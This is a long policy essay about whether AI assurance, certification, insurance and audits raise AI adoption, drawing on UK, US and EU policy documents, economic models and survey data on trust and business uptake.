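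The size alone is reason for caution. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, issued on the same day as the roadmap, puts the contribution of all British AI companies at £11.8 billion. AI assurance would have to become a bigger business than the whole of British AI was in 2025. That is possible, because the AI sector is also growing fast, but in 2024 Kyle himself compared AI assurance with cyber security assurance, a mature trade worth nearly £4 billion.

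The condition attached to the £18.8 billion forecast also makes it weaker support for the adoption argument. DSIT wrote in 2024 that assurance is "a derivative product", meaning that people buy more of it when they use more AI. The higher forecast seems to depend on this, since it assumes that barriers to using AI come down and assurance then grows. Ministers cite it for the opposite claim, that more assurance will lead people to use AI. Both effects could be real and reinforce each other, but the forecast assumes wide adoption, so it isn't evidence of what causes it.

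By June 2026 the two figures had become hard to tell apart. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the professional body for IT, repeats the £18.8 billion figure "if barriers to AI adoption are addressed". It also quotes Sue Daley of the trade association techUK, who predicts six-fold growth, or roughly the older £6.5 billion, "if market barriers are addressed".

### From the roadmap to the consortium

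DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance: qualifications for the people who do it, certificates for the methods they use, and accreditation for the firms. It chose to begin with the people because standards for the methods were still too new. The roadmap did not cover certificates for AI products themselves. In DSIT's own focus groups, members of the public judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a kitemark. The roadmap's approach fits poorly with this finding, because a code of ethics for auditors does not put a mark on anything a customer sees.

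The consortium that DSIT had promised started work in June 2026 for an initial year. BCS leads it, and the other members include the British Standards Institution, the national accreditation service UKAS, NPL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Its main first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that different kinds of assurance require. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* mentions a professional register as the likely way for auditors to show that they follow the code. Narayan, the AI minister, said at the launch that Britons "need to be able to trust" AI if they are to benefit from it.

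The roadmap's other main promise was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, due to open for applications in spring 2026. This part of the plan deals most directly with powerful AI. DSIT wrote that AI performing at or above human level on most mental tasks "looks increasingly likely to emerge in the near future", and that the market had little incentive to invest in ways of checking it.

In January 2026 the government awarded NPL a £10.5 million contract, without competition, to run a Centre for AI Measurement until March 2030, according to the procurement service Find a Tender. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the fund. If the contract comes out of the fund's £11 million, most of the money for new assurance firms has gone to a state-owned laboratory. That may still be a good use of it, because auditors need reliable measurements to offer a useful service. The OECD's entry *UK AI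 Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July.

The government could also create demand for assurance by requiring it for the AI it buys. In a written answer to Parliament in June 2026, a DSIT minister said that the government already set baseline security requirements for its suppliers and was "considering" how to support more assurance of specific products. If the government were convinced that independent checks unlock adoption, one might have expected it to require them for its own AI by then.

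### Lemons and certificates

DSIT admits that buyers can't tell good assurance from bad. When DSIT wrote its roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38 per cent of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm.

The economist George Akerlof explained how this kind of ignorance affects a market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad used cars. Suppose half the diagnostic tools on sale to hospitals are reliable and worth £100,000 each, and the other half are unreliable and worth £40,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, £70,000. If a reliable tool costs £80,000 to make, its maker stops selling it. Hospitals then realise that only the unreliable tools remain and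 offer £40,000. The reliable tools go unsold, even though a sale at £90,000 would have benefited both the hospital and the maker.

Akerlof's own example was more extreme. The quality of used cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with x below p will sell. The average car on offer has quality p/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of p, so nobody will pay p and the market collapses.

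A certificate can restore trade in such a market. In the hospital example, a test that reliably identifies the good tools is worth buying if it costs less than £20,000, the difference between a good tool's value and its production cost. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and professional licences as existing remedies. His argument gives the adoption argument its soundest economic basis, because it explains how safety work increases sales without relying on any assumption about the public's mood.

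Certification works only if a certificate is harder to get for a bad product than for a good one. A seller who pays for its own audit will prefer an easy auditor. If customers can't judge auditors, the easy ones will take business from the strict ones, and certificates will no longer separate good products from bad. Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, and the banks whose securities they rated paid their fees. DSIT's choice to start with auditors' qualifications makes more sense given this risk, though a code of ethics doesn't change who pays the auditor.

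### An insurer with money at stake

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) holds that the body behind a certificate should lose money when the certificate is wrong. Rune Kvist, an early employee of Anthropic, founded the company with Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani, who had helped to run METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors.

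AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines the seller's policies and safeguards, and testers attack the agent to see whether they can make it leak data, invent facts or act without permission. A certificate lasts a year, with further tests during that time, and the results help determine the terms on which the seller can insure the agent.

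The company that sells the agent pays, because its business customers want reassurance. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced that it had obtained the certificate and insurance for its voice agents, and the office-automation company UiPath also obtained the certificate. These customers are mostly worried about familiar kinds of losses, such as Air Canada's in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a bereavement fare.

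In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Kvist, Dattani and Wang argue that insurance, standards and audits strengthen one another. Insurers pay for losses, so they find out what prevents them and write this into standards. Auditors check that companies comply, and those that do pay lower premiums. Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risks accurately, because they lose customers if they exaggerate a risk and pay more claims if they underestimate it. The essay cites the fire insurers of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia and the American car insurers who founded a road safety institute in 1959 and later ran crash tests.

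It also contains a version of the adoption argument based on accidents rather than trust. The founders fear that China will dominate if the West slows down alone, but they expect that if the West speeds ahead carelessly, a disaster will stop AI as accidents stopped nuclear power.

The history supports them on everyday losses such as house fires and car crashes, which happen often enough that insurers soon learn which precautions work. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, so an insurer could undercharge for that risk for decades and not find out until one happened. AIUC-1 does address catastrophic risk, by requiring safeguards against the use of AI for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But a company that builds a customer service agent on somebody else's model controls only a small part of that risk, and the model's developer controls most of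 it.

### Auditing the developers

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI until October 2024, wants auditors to examine the companies developing it. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that tries to establish what a good audit would be and who might demand one. AVERI does not sell audits itself.

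In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues describe auditors who would use secure access to non-public information to check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and to compare its systems and practices with standards. An audit would cover the whole company, so it could include a model that staff use internally and that has never been released. The risks it would examine include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of the model, and wider social effects.

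The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the outside testing that some companies already allow, in which the tester has little time and depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. Higher levels require more access and make it harder for the company to hide something. The top level would be strong enough for rival states to rely on in a treaty. If an audit report stated its level, readers would know how much to believe it, which would solve part of Akerlof's problem.

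Donors fund AVERI's work. It had raised $7.5 million of a $13 million target at its launch, and AIUC was among the donors. Donor funding avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a client can replace its auditor, but AVERI's income therefore doesn't show whether anyone would pay for such audits. Brundage hoped that insurers, investors and large customers would ask for audits even if no law required them.

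There are some signs of this for ordinary products. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reports that investors are asking for assurance evidence before they invest, that insurers consider it when offering cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK's members include firms that would profit from this trend, so the claim deserves some skepticism. It also applies much more to companies that use AI than to the few that build frontier models.

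### Insurers who want nothing to do with it

The Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025) that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

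Specialists can still insure AI risks that general insurers exclude. Since 2018, Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised. When general insurers stopped covering cyber-attacks under ordinary policies, specialists began to sell separate cyber insurance. AIUC could gain customers in the same way, because a company that finds a gap in its general policy has a new reason to buy a certificate and a specialist policy.

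Insurers' reason for retreating matters more for catastrophic risk than the retreat itself. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a fault in one AI model that caused thousands of losses at once.

For example, suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a £1 million claim this year. If the firms' accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or £100 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. If the firms all use the same model, and either every firm has a claim or none does, there is a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 claims, or £10 billion. The average cost is £100 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs many times more capital to survive a bad year. Better audits would not remove this problem, because even a well-tested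 model can have a fault that affects every customer.

### A risk that nobody pays to reduce

The obstacle discussed so far is that buyers and insurers can't tell what they are getting. Another obstacle would remain even if everyone had full information. The following invented example uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

If an AI company has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost society £100 billion, the expected cost is £10 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk for £1 million a year would save society £5 million a year on average, five times its price.

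But the company is worth £1 billion and cannot lose more than that. To its owners, the expected cost of the disaster is £100,000 a year. Halving it would save them £50,000 but cost £1 million, so they don't do it. That decision isn't a mistake and doesn't break any promise. The other £4.95 million of benefit would go to people who are not part of the deal.

Customers won't make up the difference, because the £5 million comes to about 7p a year for each of Britain's roughly 70 million people, who are all protected whether or not they buy the certified product. Economists call such a benefit a positive externality, and Frontier Economics lists positive externalities among the four main barriers in the assurance market. This barrier differs from the information problem that Akerlof described, because even a perfect certificate would leave the company's financial calculation unchanged.

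A certificate could still help by bundling. Suppose customers want an assurance label because it shows that a product rarely leaks data, and the label also requires the £1 million measure. If the label brings in an extra £2 million of profit, the company will pay for the measure even if it doesn't care about the disaster. This is the best commercial hope for reducing catastrophic risk, and the rules in AIUC-1 on weapons and cyber-attacks look like a small case of it. It works only as long as no rival offers a cheaper label that is just as good on data leaks but doesn't require the measure, because customers would have little reason to refuse it.

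### Liability, compulsory insurance and audit

One way the law can change the company's decision is to make it pay for all the harm it causes. In the example, the company would choose the measure if it stood to lose £20 billion or more, because halving the risk would then be worth at least £1 million a year. But it has only £1 billion to lose. The legal scholar Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for the harm they might do take too little care, however strict the law is.

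Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way round it. Courts would impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, while the company still has money to pay. In the invented case, suppose the same weakness also creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a £10 million accident, and the measure would halve that chance too. The part of the disaster that the company could never pay for has an expected cost of £9.9 million a year. To charge for it through the smaller accident, a court would have to add £990 million to the £10 million bill. The company would then buy the measure.

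In this calculation, the damages under Weil's proposal would use up everything the company has, and the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. If the disaster happens without a smaller accident first, the extra damages come too late to prevent it.

Compulsory insurance tackles the lack of money directly. If the company had to insure against the full £100 billion, a fair premium would be about £10 million a year without the measure and £5 million with it, so the measure would pay for itself. The insurer would also want an audit to confirm that the measure was in place, and AIUC recommends this combination of insurance and audit. But insurers are already excluding much smaller AI losses, so it is hard to see who would provide the cover.

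Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under a 1957 law, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together these provide about $16 billion, or roughly £12 billion. If AI companies had a similar scheme, the measure in the example would be worth £600,000 a year to the company, twelve times as much as before but still less than it costs. To make the measure worth its cost, the scheme would have to be larger, or the state would have to cover the rest and charge for doing so. Insurance can't cover the worst cases, such as a disaster that killed most people, because few people would be left to make claims and nobody could pay them.

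If audits are mandatory, the law can require a safety measure and have an independent auditor check it, without having to make a disaster expensive for the company. Compulsion would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. The Social Market Foundation paper recommended a three-year path to mandatory assurance standards, so at least some of those who promoted assurance to Labour as a growth industry did not expect the market alone to make companies take safety measures.

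The regulator then has the difficult task of deciding which measures are worth requiring. If the true risk in the example were 1 in 100,000, the measure would save society only £500,000 a year and the rule would waste money. Nobody can measure such risks well, and courts and insurers would face the same uncertainty. Companies may also treat the checklist as the goal and pay for whatever satisfies the auditor most cheaply.

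A defence official whom Karner and colleagues interviewed described a sensible division of labour in which the government sets the criteria and thresholds, outside firms test against them, and the government then validates the result itself or through another tester. For frontier AI, this would require enough people able to do the work and a law giving auditors access to the models. The British consortium is helping to build that workforce, and its map of what auditors need to see could help in drafting the law. But the code it is writing is voluntary, so developers can still refuse to give auditors access to their models.

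## The Tony Blair Institute's poll and other evidence on trust and use

Ministers who fund alignment research to raise adoption and firms that sell AI assurance assume that distrust keeps people from using AI. A widely reported British poll seems to support them. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI: Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption* (2025), 38 per cent of adults named a lack of trust as a barrier to using generative AI, more than named any other barrier.

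### What the 38 per cent distrust

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,727 people aged 16 or over in late May and early June 2025. It recruited them at random by post and supplied a device and data to anyone without internet access. The sample is better than most for this subject because an ordinary online panel misses many of the people least likely to use AI.

Thirty-eight per cent of respondents cited a lack of trust in AI content. The institute's summary shortens this to "lack of trust in AI", which sounds like a much broader complaint. The institute attributes the result to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that chatbots sometimes produce. Someone who gave this answer may have no opinion on whether AI is dangerous, and may just have seen a chatbot make up a train time.

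Thirty-two per cent of people cited privacy as a barrier, 28 per cent ethics, 15 per cent cost and 3 per cent a lack of access. Together with the 38 per cent who cited distrust, these add up to 116 per cent, even without the people who said they weren't interested, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one barrier. The Independent's *Starmer's AI push at risk from public scepticism, think tank warns* nevertheless reported that 38 per cent saw distrust as "the main obstacle", and City AM's *Lack of trust in AI tempers Starmer's tech push* gave the figure as 38 per cent of workers.

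Press accounts also differ on how many people had used AI. According to the institute's paper, more than half of adults had used generative AI in the previous year. The Independent reported that more than half had not. The Oxford Internet Institute, where one of the paper's guest authors works, published both versions on the same page, Margetts and Mökander's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (2025). The paper also describes the 23 per cent who use AI weekly at work as "UK adults" in one place and "UK workers" in another. The sample sizes under the chart suggest that the figure refers to workers.

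Younger people are more positive about AI overall, but they cited distrust of AI content more often than older people did. People over 55 were more likely to say that AI didn't interest them. If distrust were keeping people away, one would expect roughly the opposite. The institute attributes the pattern to younger users knowing AI's limitations and working around them, and it notes that distrust is a significant concern even among people who use AI every week. The 38 per cent therefore includes people who have already adopted AI. Some of them might use it more if it made fewer mistakes. That would be a real gain, but it would come mostly from better accuracy.

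### Why users trust AI more

Among people in work, 56 per cent of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it at work every week. The institute calls the link between trust and use "a self-reinforcing spiral". In its regression, which held age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity constant, weekly users were 20 per cent more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society.

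The adoption argument depends on trust leading to use. The institute's regression predicts optimism, with use as one possible explanation. If the regression showed cause and effect, it would support the reverse claim, that people warm to AI once they have tried it. A government that believed this would fund training and free subscriptions before evaluation. Two of the institute's five recommendations, for training programmes and for events where the public can see AI at work, would make sense on that view.

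Trust and use may also be correlated without either causing the other. Suppose a town has 100 office workers, of whom 70 trust AI, and 100 builders, of whom 30 do. AI is useful in offices, so 60 per cent of the office workers use it, compared with 10 per cent of the builders, and in both groups people are equally likely to use it whether or not they trust it. A poll of the whole town would still find that 45 of the 100 people who trust AI use it (42 office workers and 3 builders), compared with 25 of the 100 who don't trust it (18 office workers and 7 builders).

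The institute's regression would account for this example, because it controls for occupation. It can't control for things that Ipsos didn't measure, such as curiosity or a manager who insists on AI. The institute acknowledges this problem in an appendix, saying that its results "should not be interpreted as providing evidence about the causal effect" of any policy. In the main text it is less careful, and recommends building trust to speed up adoption.

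The pattern also has many exceptions. About a quarter of the weekly users thought AI was a risk to society. Of the people who hadn't used it, 44 per cent did not call it a risk, so something else must have been stopping many of them.

The institute makes a better argument when it distinguishes tools that people choose, such as chatbots, from systems that others use on them, such as software that screens job applicants or benefit claims. People can't decline the second kind, so those who distrust it have to act through courts and elections. The Dutch government stopped using SyRI, a system that searched official data for signs of benefit fraud, after a court ruled against it. The institute also points to genetically modified crops, whose market remains small in many countries because the public dislikes them.

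Surveys that ask people what stops them from using AI cannot detect this kind of resistance, but it could matter a great deal for the public services that ministers want AI to transform. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reported on a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the charity Nesta. Only 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all.

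However, attitudes depend heavily on what AI is used for. In an earlier Ipsos survey that the institute cites, the share of people comfortable with using AI to improve traffic flow was 53 percentage points larger than the share who were uncomfortable. For political advertising aimed at individuals, the uncomfortable share was 57 points larger. General reassurance about AI is unlikely to change the second result much, because people who object to being manipulated would still object if the AI were reliable.

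### What firms say stops them

The growth that ministers hope for depends more on firms than on individuals. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) includes telephone interviews with 3,500 British firms of at least five employees, conducted between February and May 2025. Only 16 per cent used AI and 5 per cent planned to. Asked what prevented them from adopting AI, or had in the past, 71 per cent of firms said they had not identified a use for it and 60 per cent said they lacked skills or knowledge. Far fewer cited unclear regulation (28 per cent), cost (23 per cent) or ethical concerns (22 per cent).

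DSIT's published list of answers does not include distrust, so we can't tell from it exactly where trust ranks. The department did ask about trust in longer interviews with 100 of the firms. Many described themselves as cautious, mainly about data security and accuracy, but most said these concerns had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. The exceptions included a transport company that tried cameras meant to detect people near its lorries, found them unreliable and didn't install any more.

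DSIT also reports that ethical concerns were the most "significant" barrier, but this supports the adoption argument less than it seems to, because few firms cited ethics. Of those that did, 80 per cent called it a significant barrier, the highest share for any answer. Multiplying the share of firms that cited each barrier by the share of those firms that called it significant gives about 18 per cent of all firms for ethics, 44 per cent for the lack of a use and 36 per cent for the lack of skills.

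More recent figures are similar. In *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that 41 per cent of firms with at least ten employees had met no barrier to adopting AI in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, cited by about 18 per cent of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost was a barrier for 7 to 14 per cent of firms, depending on their size. Firms cited employees' concerns and regulation less often.

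The US Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not. In North Carolina, 63 per cent said AI was not applicable to their business, as Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. Lack of knowledge was cited by 22 per cent, as were worries about privacy or security, while 7 per cent cited cost and 6 per cent a shortage of skilled workers. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that the state is close to the national average in current and planned use of AI, though that comparison doesn't cover firms' reasons for not planning to use it.

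These surveys probably exaggerate how many firms have no use for AI. A firm that has never looked into it will naturally say it hasn't found a use. One shop manager told DSIT's interviewers it was hard to picture what AI would do in a shop. Firms that have considered AI and decided against it may be more informative.

*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council that advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports these companies' reasons using 2025 data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Lack of expertise was still the most common reason, at 70 per cent, but 54 per cent cited unclear legal consequences and 53 per cent feared breaching data protection or privacy. Only 18 per cent said AI was not useful to them.

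Firms seem to adopt AI in two stages. They first have to find a use for it, and most firms without AI have not done so. Those that find a use then run into problems with skills, law and data, some of which assurance or clearer rules could solve. DSIT's figures also suggest this, with 43 per cent of firms planning to adopt AI complaining of unclear regulation, compared with 28 per cent of all firms. The adoption argument therefore fits firms close to adopting AI better than the rest, but that group is small. The firms in Eurostat's figures made up 11 per cent of the EU firms it covered, so worries about data protection were holding back only about 6 per cent of all the firms covered. That share could grow as more firms find uses for AI.

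The ranking of barriers also depends on which answers a survey offers. YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK* listed reliability and accuracy as a possible barrier, and 65 per cent of the small firms surveyed chose it, while 51 per cent chose data security and privacy. This is the best survey evidence that distrust holds firms back, although it covers only small firms that already use software. *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, based on a survey of 1,320 small and medium-sized firms, instead emphasises cost, skills and "a need to see proof that it works". Such proof could reassure firms that distrust AI, but it could also help firms that see no use for it, so it is hard to say which problem these firms have.

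Consumers are similarly divided. City AM cites an American Ipsos survey in which 31 per cent said they didn't use AI tools more because they didn't trust them to be accurate or useful, while 29 per cent saw no need for them and 19 per cent saw no benefit. If each person gave only one reason, as the article implies, more people cited a lack of need or benefit (48 per cent in total) than a lack of trust.

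| Survey | Who answered | No use or need | Skills or knowledge | Cost | Answers closest to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | British firms with 5 or more employees | 71% | 60% | 23% | Ethical concerns, 22% |
| Smith | North Carolina firms not planning to use AI | 63% | Knowledge, 22%; skilled workers, 6% | 7% | Privacy or security, 22% |
| AI Council at BCCI | EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | 18% | 70% | not given | Data protection or privacy, 53% |
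| YouGov | Small British firms that use software | not given | not given | not given | Reliability and accuracy, 65% |
| City AM | American consumers | 29% | not given | 7% | Distrust of results, 31% |

None of the answers in the table concerns catastrophic risk. When DSIT's interviewers asked firms what "safe" AI meant, the firms talked about protecting data, obeying the law and having a person check the results. Their ethical concerns were mostly about jobs, the loss of human contact and over-reliance on AI. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would not settle any of these concerns. Even if distrust were the main obstacle to adoption, the sensible way to remove it would be to work on accuracy and data security, which AISI does little work on.

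There is some evidence that people's trust in AI depends partly on testing. A few of DSIT's interviewees said they trusted AI because they believed its makers had tested it rigorously, and some trusted big brand names. They did not seem to have checked. A scandal could destroy this kind of trust, and a survey taken beforehand would not show how much of today's use depends on it.

Large firms in regulated industries may also be different. City AM quotes Rehan Jalil, the founder of Securiti AI, on a North American bank that announced about 100 AI projects but couldn't start any until it had controls over which data the models could use and who could see the results. Jalil's company sells such controls, so he has an interest in telling the story, but a bank has good reasons to settle those questions first.

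### Rising use and low trust

Among British firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12 per cent in September 2023 to about 35 per cent in June 2026, according to the ONS. Fifty-five per cent of employees said they used AI for work or education, so many people were probably using it without any decision by their employer.

American figures are lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, as did 37 per cent of those with 250 or more employees. The ONS figure for British firms of that size was 49 per cent, and even for firms with fewer than ten employees it was 28 per cent. Using answers from about 117,000 firms to the same Census Bureau survey, which had a response rate of around 10 per cent, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues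 found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how a survey asks about it. The ONS gives firms a list of specific technologies, while the Census Bureau asks about AI in general, which may explain part of the gap between the two countries. Another study cited by the ONS, based on a survey of senior executives, found that 71 per cent of British firms and 78 per cent of American ones use AI. The increase in the ONS series is more reliable than the level in any one survey, because the ONS has used the same measure since 2023.

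Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems and 43 per cent thought existing regulation was adequate. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*, half of the Australians surveyed used AI regularly but only 36 per cent were willing to trust it. At least 14 per cent of them therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

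People can also trust AI more in practice than they say they do in surveys. The Tony Blair Institute cites a finding by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that two-thirds of employees had relied on AI output without checking it, and that more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. These employees might do better if they trusted AI a little less.

Competition helps to explain why firms adopt AI despite having doubts about it. Many of the AI users DSIT interviewed had adopted it to keep up with competitors, and they believed that most firms already used it, although only 16 per cent did. One called it "imperative to survival". A manager who believes that will probably buy AI before trusting it.

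Distrust may still limit how extensively people use AI, as the adoption argument implies, even if it doesn't stop them from trying it. The ONS found that only 10 per cent of the firms using AI used it extensively, and the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023. Distrust may, for instance, keep firms that are happy to use chatbots from using agents.

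DSIT's survey gives this idea some support. Only 7 per cent of firms using AI had adopted agents, compared with 85 per cent for tools that process or write text. Among firms that used or planned to use each technology, 31 or 32 per cent had met significant barriers with agents, compared with 18 per cent with text tools. But agents were new in early 2025 and harder to set up, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from distrust.

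Whether adoption leads to growth also looks uncertain so far. In the same survey, 56 per cent of the firms using AI said their employees had become more productive, but 77 per cent had seen no change in revenue and only 12 per cent had seen an increase.

### How an experiment could test the argument

*7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Of these residents, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey. This is encouraging for the adoption argument, but the respondents were predicting how they would feel, and someone can feel more comfortable with AI without using it more.

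A randomised experiment would be a better test. For example, researchers could offer 2,000 people the same AI tool for checking a tax return, and tell half of them, chosen at random, that an independent laboratory has certified it. Age, occupation and curiosity would be about the same in both groups, so a clear difference in how many people used the tool would have to come from the certificate.

Such experiments need large samples to detect a modest effect. Suppose 50 per cent of people use the tool without the certificate and 54 per cent with it. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) is about 2.2 percentage points. A gap of 4 points is less than twice that, so chance could easily explain it. With 3,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

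The wording of the certificate would matter even more for the adoption argument. Users already want to know whether a tax tool gets tax right, so a label stating that it does would address an existing concern. But a label stating that a laboratory has checked whether the underlying model would help terrorists build a biological weapon might put people off, because they had never connected a tax tool with such a risk. Ministers who justify alignment research as a way to raise adoption are in effect assuming that labels of the second kind work too, and a positive result for the first kind would not show that they do.

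It would also be worth giving a third group an official-looking certificate from a body that had tested nothing. If it raised use as much as the real certificate did, that would suggest safety work increases trust only by providing a convincing certificate.

### Safety for its own sake

Ministers usually treat safety as a means to adoption, but the public may want it whatever its effect on adoption. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues for stricter rules in *Great (public) expectations* (2025), using the institute's poll of 1,928 UK adults from late 2025. In that poll, 89 per cent agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters agreed that some uses should be restricted or banned on ethical or social grounds even if they bring economic benefits, and 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing.

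If these answers are sincere, most people would accept less growth, or at least slower growth, in return for safety, so the public does not need to hear that safety is good for growth.

There are reasons to discount the 89 per cent somewhat. It is awkward to disagree with a statement in favour of safety, and the pollsters did not say how much things would slow down. Nobody can prove a general-purpose AI system strictly safe, so people who meant the statement literally would have to oppose chatbots that many of them use. But the results are hard to dismiss as mere politeness towards the pollster, because only 38 per cent agreed that keeping up with other countries on AI was important "even if this means lighter rules".

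People can also use AI every day and want much stricter rules for it without contradicting themselves. Someone may drive to work and still vote for limits on exhaust fumes, because leaving one car at home would be inconvenient and would hardly change the air. Giving up a chatbot would do even less to prevent a catastrophe, whereas a law would bind every developer. Someone very worried about loss of control therefore has little reason to stop using AI, and that worry may never affect the adoption figures, though it is more likely to affect how the person votes.

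The rapid rise in use weakens the adoption argument as a way to get attention for catastrophic risk, because a minister who looks only at adoption figures may conclude that people are satisfied with how safe AI is now.

Parker herself also argues that making AI "safe before sale" is a faster route to public confidence and so to use. Her best evidence is about professionals. In a study of British general practice by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adopting AI. Parker adds that many police forces lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without a clear legal framework. Doctors and police officers have to answer for their mistakes to patients and courts, so they have more reason than most users to wait for rules.

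The two arguments can also work against each other. In the same poll, 84 per cent of respondents were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulates AI. A minister who tells these people that safety matters because it will increase the use of AI may confirm their suspicion. Parker's stronger case is the one that would still hold if safety slowed adoption, since 89 per cent of respondents said they would want safety even then.

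## The European Union's case for trustworthy AI

The European Union wrote the adoption argument into law. Its AI Act of 2024 lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes, and companies that sell AI in Europe must obey it whether or not their customers care about safety. In July 2026, days before many of the Act's main duties were to take effect, the EU postponed them, largely to spare companies costs.

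### Excellence and trust

A High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, made "trustworthy AI" an official term. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group received more than 500 comments on its first draft and presented the final guidelines in April 2019. The group wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, which are all qualities of the system rather than measures of what the public thinks of it.

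The guidelines were voluntary, but they came with an assessment list for companies, which more than 350 organisations tested. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarised their feedback, which was that existing law in many sectors didn't specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

The Commission's white paper proposed two "ecosystems". The ecosystem of excellence covered funding, skills and testing centres. Europe had invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America, and the Commission hoped to attract more than €20 billion a year. The ecosystem of trust meant regulation. "Trustworthiness is also a prerequisite for its uptake," the Commission wrote, and it called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", alongside a lack of investment and skills. It argued, without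 citing a survey or study, that clear rules would build trust among consumers and businesses and "therefore speed up the uptake of the technology".

It expected the rules to give citizens "the confidence to take up AI applications" and to give companies and public bodies "the legal certainty to innovate using AI". A law can easily do one without the other. For example, a strict but vague law might reassure patients while leaving a hospital's lawyers unsure what the hospital may buy. Legal uncertainty later became the main reason for delay.

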